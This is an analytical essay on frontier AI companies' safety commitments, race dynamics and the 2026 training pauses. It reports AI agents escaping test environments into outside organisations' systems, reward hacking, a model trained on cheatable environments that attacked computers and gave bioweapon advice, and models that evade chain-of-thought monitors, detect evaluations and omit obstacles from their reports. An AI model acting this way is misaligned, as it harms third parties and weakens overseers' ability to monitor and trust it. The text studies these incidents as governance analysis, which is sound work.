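The new version also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this line, but admitted that it was getting harder to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the danger that its models might sabotage its work, so it gave up less openness than the timing suggests, but it no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

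### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in once models became dangerous, but the federal government had come to care more about competitiveness and growth.

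Some of the future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that kept its old promise might then have to pause for years.

Anthropic's main argument in the new policy is about competitors. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the acceptance condition, this amounts to claiming that k can be negative. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

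Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model was safe, because calling it dangerous would require a pause. Removing that requirement makes an honest assessment easier. Anthropic could also have removed the incentive by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. It objects that no well-established organisations exist to review its risk assessments. Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to use such organisations would encourage people to create them.

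### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Karnofsky said he had always expected the first policy to change, perhaps beyond recognition, because nobody had managed this kind of risk before. In earlier writing on such commitments, he had also proposed escape clauses for companies with careless rivals. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause alone if necessary.

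In the comments on Karnofsky's post, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy in just those terms more than a dozen times and had told the critic to hold the company to it. The critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another objected that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more but to keep the rule that it would pause in case of danger, and that some had chosen their careers on that basis.

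Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised by how few specific examples people had given him. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz examined how far Anthropic had benefited from people's trust in its commitments and concluded that it had broken promises that many had relied on. If so, part of the harm fell on staff who had turned down other work because they believed in the policy, while Anthropic had already gained from hiring them.

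Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy, and that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand. Another critic pointed out that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so stood to gain a fortune from the company's stock market listing. This financial interest is a reason to examine his arguments carefully, but it does not refute them.

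Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought that if Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exception, or drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they noted that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, because a company gives up a great deal by pausing. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then explains why it is continuing would attract much less attention.

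They also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar frameworks might now follow Anthropic in weakening theirs, without publishing more in return. They argued that if competition is really the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei's public call for pacing came about seven months after the new policy.

### Revisions from April to August 2026

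In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require a pause. The sentence remains in the 8 July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic called the addition a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. The sentence is only a statement of willingness, since nobody could show that Anthropic had not strongly considered a pause.

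Later in April, Anthropic let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. This moved some control to people without equity in the company. In July it narrowed internal access to the complete reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

The July version also defines a highly capable model more precisely, and both promises to delay depend on that definition. Anthropic's models qualify if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The second test is not met if progress stays at its usual pace, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which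 a steady trend does not suggest. But AI could do a large share of the company's research before either promise to delay applied.

Eastern Eye reported that Anthropic updated the policy again in August and that the policy covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of human control. The July version had no separate category for cyberattacks, so the August revision may have added one. Eastern Eye didn't mention any change to the promises to delay.

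### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's equivalent of the policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

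This clause is narrower than Anthropic's October 2024 exception, which could apply before a rival had crossed any threshold. It also leaves OpenAI's normal safeguards in force until a rival acts, whereas Anthropic's version 3.0 starts from weaker commitments and adds to them if rivals are careful. But OpenAI alone would judge whether the conditions held, and remaining more protective than a careless rival may require very little. If safeguards were scored out of 10, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 and still be more protective than a rival at 3.

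Both companies rely on marginal risk, the danger one developer adds to what others have already created. Five developers could each argue correctly that stopping alone would change little, and the danger from all five would remain.

### Why a promise to pause weakens as the pause approaches

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who makes it will later have reason to abandon it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government announces that it will not build flood defences on a flood plain, to deter people from building houses there. If people build there anyway, the government will then prefer to protect the houses. Anyone who foresees this can ignore the announcement.

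A promise to pause has a similar weakness. In an invented example, a young company thinks there is a 20% chance that it will have to pause within three years, at a cost of $500 million. The promise's expected cost is $100 million, so it is worth making if it attracts recruits, funding and goodwill worth more than that. Three years later, the danger that requires a pause has arrived, but the company has grown, so pausing would cost $5 billion, and the recruits have already joined. If the pause is worth $0.29 billion to the company, like the three months of testing in the earlier example, it will keep its promise only if breaking it would do more than $4.71 billion of damage to its reputation.

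Anthropic's revision fits this pattern, but that does not prove that cost was the motive. Between 2023 and 2026 Anthropic also learned that its tests were ambiguous and that Congress was not going to act, which could have changed its mind. The danger of careless rivals, however, was not new. Karnofsky and METR had suggested escape clauses for it in the early days of these policies. The biggest changes by 2026 were that the costly safeguards were closer and that a pause would put more revenue at risk.

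In the story behind Karnofsky's phrase, Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them not to release him, however much he begged. Anthropic's board could release the company from its promise at any time. A law, a contract with a large penalty, or a veto for the Trust would have made the promise harder to withdraw.

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could instead promise a minimum number of staff or amount of investment for its safety goals. The company would start paying for such a promise at once, so outsiders would not have to wait years to learn whether it meant it. They would still need to see the staffing and spending figures, since OpenAI's pledge of computing power failed largely out of public view.

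### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure from competitors in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team dislikes losing. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

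Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − D. By overtaking, the rival gains at most s − D. By letting the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. It therefore stays behind as long as:

s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s

This simplifies to e × s ≤ D, or s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses:

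s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1

This is the safest outcome in which neither team would gain by changing its choice alone. With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader chooses s = 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. With e = 0.5, it can choose s = 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The rival could still win by choosing s just below 0.3, but winning at that risk is worth no more to it than losing to the leader, which is worth half of 0.6.

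| Lead D | Dislike of losing e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

Halving e, the dislike of losing, makes the race as safe as doubling D, the lead. If full safety takes 12 months of extra work, a lead of 0.3 is 3.6 months, about the distance that Amodei describes between American developers. If e = 1, the leader spends exactly its lead on safety, which is close to what Anthropic promises in version 3.0. If e is smaller, the leader can spend more time on safety than its lead, because the rival won't take every risk to win. Zarkesh complains that Anthropic's staff have an incentive to think badly of rivals, which would raise e and make everyone less safe.

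Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can grow with the number of teams, and that it grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A developer that publishes how strong its unreleased models are may therefore intensify the race, though outsiders need this information to judge the risk.

The model leaves out much of what companies face. It has one race with one winner, whereas frontier developers release new AI models every few months and several of them earn billions at once. In the model, safety only slows a team down and never attracts customers. Teams cannot sign agreements, governments cannot intervene, and nobody learns from accidents during the race. The percentages therefore illustrate how the lead and the dislike of losing interact, and are not forecasts.

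### When a larger catastrophe does not slow the race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two developers choosing when to deploy a powerful AI. A catastrophe would harm both equally, whichever caused it. In the model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make the developers more cautious.

Suppose, for example, that the first developer to deploy gains $100 billion, and that any deployment carries a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each developer $1 trillion. A developer that is sure its rival will deploy expects to lose $200 billion if it waits, but only $100 billion if it goes first. If the catastrophe would cost each developer $10 trillion, the expected losses are $2 trillion and $1.9 trillion, so going first is still better by $100 billion. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice, because the developer faces the same risk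 either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The result depends on what each developer expects of the other. If each were sure that the other would hold back, neither would deploy, because deploying would mean an expected loss of $100 billion and holding back would mean no loss. Tan describes a related model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation is stable if the harm from the risk outweighs the advantage of being first. Developers in that model can still choose restraint before the race begins, whereas those in Tan's already assume that their rival is racing.

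The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever wins. Suppose a developer believes its own AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's carries 20%. Going first is then worth $200 billion more to it than letting the rival go first if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and $1.1 trillion more if it would cost $10 trillion. If a company trusts its own safety work more than its rivals', as Anthropic does, then the more it fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to stay ahead. If it is wrong about being safer, this belief only speeds up the race.

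In Tan's model, as in the older one, competition makes developers less careful than society would want, and they race less when winning matters less to them. Tan proposes that the winner share its gains, which would have the same effect as a lower e. Tan also proposes making a developer liable for twice what a catastrophe would cost a single developer. In the example, that liability is $2 trillion, about fifteen times what Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Tan's model does not test the older model's finding that a large lead allows more safety, because its two developers start out equal.

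Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. This is not true of today's chatbot market, but it might become true if the first AI to automate its own development left everyone else behind. The pressure to race would then be greatest just when a pause was most useful. Tan predicts that even a smaller disaster would not slow such a race, since the prize would be as large as before. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind, but OpenAI did pause some of its training afterwards.

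## Training pauses after the incidents of summer 2026

In both Tan's model and the older one, a developer has little reason to stop when its rivals are close behind. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training or testing in the summer of 2026, without any agreement between them, after each discovered that AI agents under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer by itself, often over many steps.

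### The incidents

Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI later admitted in a technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The news prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests in another organisation's environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. At both companies, the models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could see what they were capable of.

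More incidents came to light in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The agents did not appear to have revealed any non-public information. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

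### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected projects one at a time and let each restart once it was secure. For two weeks it also suspended reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its newest models intended for customers. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

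OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and meanwhile trained and tested models on a smaller scale. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The September pause was broader and probably shorter. OpenAI stopped the training run in which the agent had reached the chatbot. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. (Inference means running a model to produce answers or actions.) It announced the wider pause on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause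 over security concerns*. That count starts from the incident on 20 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

OpenAI never resumed training the model involved. It is also blocking its other frontier models from the live internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

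The September incident suggests that OpenAI had restarted training too early in August. Under the rules it published on 18 August, staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind was false, and were otherwise to pause the activity. On 20 September, OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then had its own agents attack its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection to the outside. Many of those weaknesses had presumably existed when the large run restarted on 28 August.

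OpenAI's monitors did notice the agent, and the company said its attacking agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

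Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause as a positive sign. She argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that measure the August pause was too short. OpenAI also had to judge how much time was enough after losing several safety leaders, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

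### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI also slowed down Astra, a new model that was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August it disclosed that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos in April, made for similar reasons, only limited sales.

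On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it launched the model for a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Business customers and Pro subscribers began to get it the next day, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Companies often launch products in stages, so this short restriction hardly counts as an immediate sacrifice for safety.

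The restriction on advanced cybersecurity work was more substantial. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for it, and planned a wider programme for defenders later. It also warned ordinary customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

OpenAI reported a large improvement in behaviour on tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in and run without the usual safeguards. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of the tests (48% according to the launch page), while Astra tried in none. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of evaluations.

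In late September OpenAI went further and shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

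Anthropic's response to the July incidents was narrower. In late July it stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped internal ones too. It also paused those models' reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments, but kept training its models in other environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the results, such as programming problems with automatic checks.

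By 31 August both kinds of evaluation had resumed with new protections, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most reinforcement learning had restarted after several weeks, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also required its outside testers to adopt stricter practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the test system was properly sealed.

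News coverage of the pauses also mentioned that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that product teams had stopped developing new features. Fortune noted that these moves began in April, so they were not a response to anything Anthropic learned in July. The company's security team had seen that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that Anthropic's use of agents was growing faster than its defences. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, which is where the models got out.

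Anthropic had also interrupted its training twice before the summer. In February it undid three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to reward hack, or earn rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use and fixed those before reinstating them.

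An experiment gives some reason to think this work reduces risk. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test system and attack other computers. It would also give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy whoever was grading it. The same model before this training and several models already on sale did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows faulty environments can cause dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show how much safer an ordinary training run becomes after a month of repairs.

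The table lists the interruptions from April onwards and how each had ended by early December.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most new product features, while 150 engineers and others improved security | Early April to early summer for most teams | Teams returned once they met the criteria |
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | It rebuilt the system and its review process |
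| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | From late July until some time in August | They resumed under stricter rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for customers | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under tighter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | It restarted the run |
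| OpenAI | Training, testing and internal tool use of its most capable models | At most 11 days, until 1 October | It resumed without live internet access |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing frontier models again by mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with lower prices than their predecessors and answers up to 30% faster, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released its next flagship eight days later. By early December only Anthropic had announced a new hold, which it placed on further frontier releases on 30 November.

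### The release of Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. In its defence, Anthropic had already distinguished two kinds of pacing in its post of 31 August: putting safety before speed within a company when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which requires coordination that others can verify. Amodei was asking for the second kind, and no such coordination existed when Opus 5.5 was released. If Anthropic alone had withheld its model, customers could have bought a rival's, and k would have been small. The model was also finished, so withholding it would not have undone the research behind it.

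The case against Anthropic is that it could have withstood a month's delay, which would have shown that it was willing to give something up before its rivals did. Instead, it released the model on schedule, as a company would if it wanted only its rivals to slow down. A new model also adds to the competitive pressure that Amodei wanted to reduce.

Given the release, Amodei's essay is evidence only of a conditional willingness to hold back. Anthropic did hold back alone on 30 November, which makes his concern more believable but also suggests that the company could have done so in September.

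### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. It lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest models in the summer and up to 11 days of nearly all work on its most capable models in September, for a total of up to about three and a half weeks. The largest run may have been delayed by up to six weeks, depending on when OpenAI would otherwise have carried it out. Some of this time was still useful, because researchers could run smaller experiments and OpenAI used a great deal of computing power to attack its own systems.

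The lost sales are harder to estimate because OpenAI, which has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, does not have to publish quarterly accounts. Anthropic earned about $900 million a week from April to June, a rough stand-in for a developer of this size. If a new flagship model raises sales by 5% and a smaller upgrade raises them by 2% (both percentages are invented), delaying the flagship for six weeks would cost $270 million, and going without the upgrade for seven weeks would cost $126 million.

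Six weeks is probably too long for Astra, since OpenAI had not announced a release date and might have spent much of the period from late July to 3 September on ordinary preparation. Seven weeks is also the maximum for GPT-6.1 Astra, counted from the announcement in late September to the launch of its replacement. But the estimate of about $400 million leaves out customers who moved to a competitor in the meantime and stayed.

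The permanent safeguards may be a greater burden than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Over a year, that equals about ten weeks of the activity. The company requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It has also had to give up live internet access during frontier training, which may make it harder to teach models to work online.

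At Anthropic, three months of security work by 150 engineers amounts to about 37 years of labour. If each engineer costs the company $1 million a year (an invented figure), the work cost about $37 million, or 0.3% of its revenue in the same quarter. The company probably lost more from the features its product teams did not build, but nobody outside it can tell how much those would have earned.

### How far near-term reasons explain the pauses

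Short-term interests alone could explain most of these pauses. AI agents had entered other firms' systems, which could expose the companies that built them to lawsuits or prosecution. Business customers would hesitate to let an agent handle their files if it ignored limits. Lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down, though President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

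As with Mythos in April, the harm could come soon and the developer would bear much of the loss, which makes the acceptance condition easier to meet. The value of k is also close to one for harm done by OpenAI's own agents, because Google's continued training cannot cause an OpenAI agent to break into a hospital.

In November Bloomberg reported, without naming a source for the figure, that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a second break-in like the one in July would reduce this by 1%, or $12.5 billion, delays that cost $400 million would pay for themselves by making such a break-in 3.2 percentage points less likely. The 1% is invented, but even a much smaller loss of value could justify a pause of a few weeks.

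The hold on OpenAI's largest run is harder to explain this way. The run was meant for future versions of Astra and had harmed nobody, and few outsiders would have known if OpenAI had gone ahead. The company also began to require stronger evidence throughout training that its models behave as intended, which goes beyond fixing the weakness the agents had used. OpenAI may still have been worried mainly about its own near future, because a stronger model could have caused a more serious break-in that autumn.

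In September, OpenAI abandoned a model whose agent had done no apparent damage outside the company. It said its reward system had already correctly penalised the behaviour, so it could have closed the gap and continued. Fear of liability is a weak explanation for the decision. Publicity is a better one, because OpenAI announced the wider pause hours after disclosing what its agents had done on government websites. It has not said how much training it discarded, and the loss would have been small if the model was at an early stage.

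Anthropic's decisions in February and April are better evidence of concern about later harm, because the company made them before the summer's incidents and without public pressure. Most of these decisions also had commercial benefits, because a model that cheats in training is likely to be a worse programmer for customers, and stolen model weights would help competitors.

One part of the April work had less obvious commercial value. Anthropic had discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Customers would hardly notice the difference today, but overseers will need readable reasoning to catch a more capable model that is planning something harmful. Anthropic changed its systems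 to make such accidents less likely, even though the benefit would come mostly with later models. It probably gave up little to do so, since this was one repair among many during a freeze of about a month.

OpenAI's treatment of its two autumn models, however, suggests that it gave more weight to immediate problems than to future risks. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that customers would have noticed quickly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra despite two faults that would matter most in future, if a much more capable model tried to deceive its developer. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

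The model performed about as well as its predecessor on most tests of alignment, and OpenAI had added safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the launch, that its new requirements slow down releases. The similar scores did not reassure Mowshowitz, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also thinks OpenAI has no plan to stop its models from getting better at evading monitors. GPT-6.2 Astra was even more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one of those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI was willing to release a model that was worse in this respect than the one already on sale.

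## Surveys and the employee letter on slowing down together

Executives decided on the pauses of 2026, so the pauses reveal little about what their researchers would give up. Surveys and open letters are more direct evidence of researchers' opinions, but researchers give up almost nothing by answering a survey or signing a letter.

### What researchers said when asked

In spring 2023, the research organisation GovAI asked experts how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should behave. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 people, and 51 (55%) replied, including 25 who worked at AI companies (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). The experts rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows some of the practices that could make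 a company lose time, staff or its lead, adapted from the full list in Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' *New Survey*.

| What companies should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Have a significant fraction of employees work on safety rather than capabilities | 1.7 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Release powerful models in stages | 1.3 |
| Increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually | 1.2 |
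| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Not release models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |

According to *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for joint pauses, 93% of the experts agreed with the statement about pausing. Company staff rated it 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, although company staff favoured the 50 practices as a whole more than the others did. Company staff, who would have to live with a pause, may therefore have been slightly less keen on it. But the difference was not statistically significant, and they were slightly more willing than others to hold back models far ahead of the rest.

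GovAI chose people who knew about AI safety and governance, so the 25 company employees were not typical of their colleagues. Schuett and colleagues also suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement. The statement about pausing did not specify which capabilities were dangerous enough, how long the pause would last or whether competitors would pause too, so two people could both strongly agree with it and still disagree about whether a particular case called for a pause.

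Later in 2023, AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. But the researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, so many of them evidently wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress.

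Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because they took place before AI agents could break into other companies' systems. Neither specified what respondents would have to give up for a slowdown. No published survey seems to have asked the staff of frontier developers whether they would accept, say, a six-month delay that reduced the value of their shares by 10%. Researchers could ask that question twice, once with rivals also delaying and once without. The difference between the answers would measure how much of the staff's willingness depends on rivals delaying too.

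### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

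The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, nor did they promise to give up pay, refuse a project or accept a later release. Governments would do most of the work of building the tools. The letter is therefore a mild statement of willingness that even someone who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could sign.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that evening in *Pacing the Frontier*, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

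The letter's signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz's list of senior signatories did not include Altman, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

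Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees on the networking site LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn's totals come from self-reported profiles and include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Some Google signatories worked outside Google DeepMind. The 96% who did not sign on the first day were not necessarily opposed, since some may have missed the letter or disliked its wording. Senior researchers seem to have signed at a much higher rate than the workforce as a whole.

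Signing was probably easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed and the company agreed with the letter. At Meta, Zuckerberg complained the same day that rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The 62 Meta employees who had signed by that evening therefore took a greater risk than most Anthropic employees, and their signatures are better evidence of conviction. Almost a quarter of all signatories hid their names, which suggests that many still expected signing to harm them in some way.

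The comments that signatories added show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Another colleague, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Mowshowitz considers the letter's vagueness deliberate and sensible because it allowed all of them to sign. But because the letter is so broad, the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories would support a slowdown that hurt their own company.

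Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter played down the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it immediately rather than begin by praising the better commutes it might bring.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

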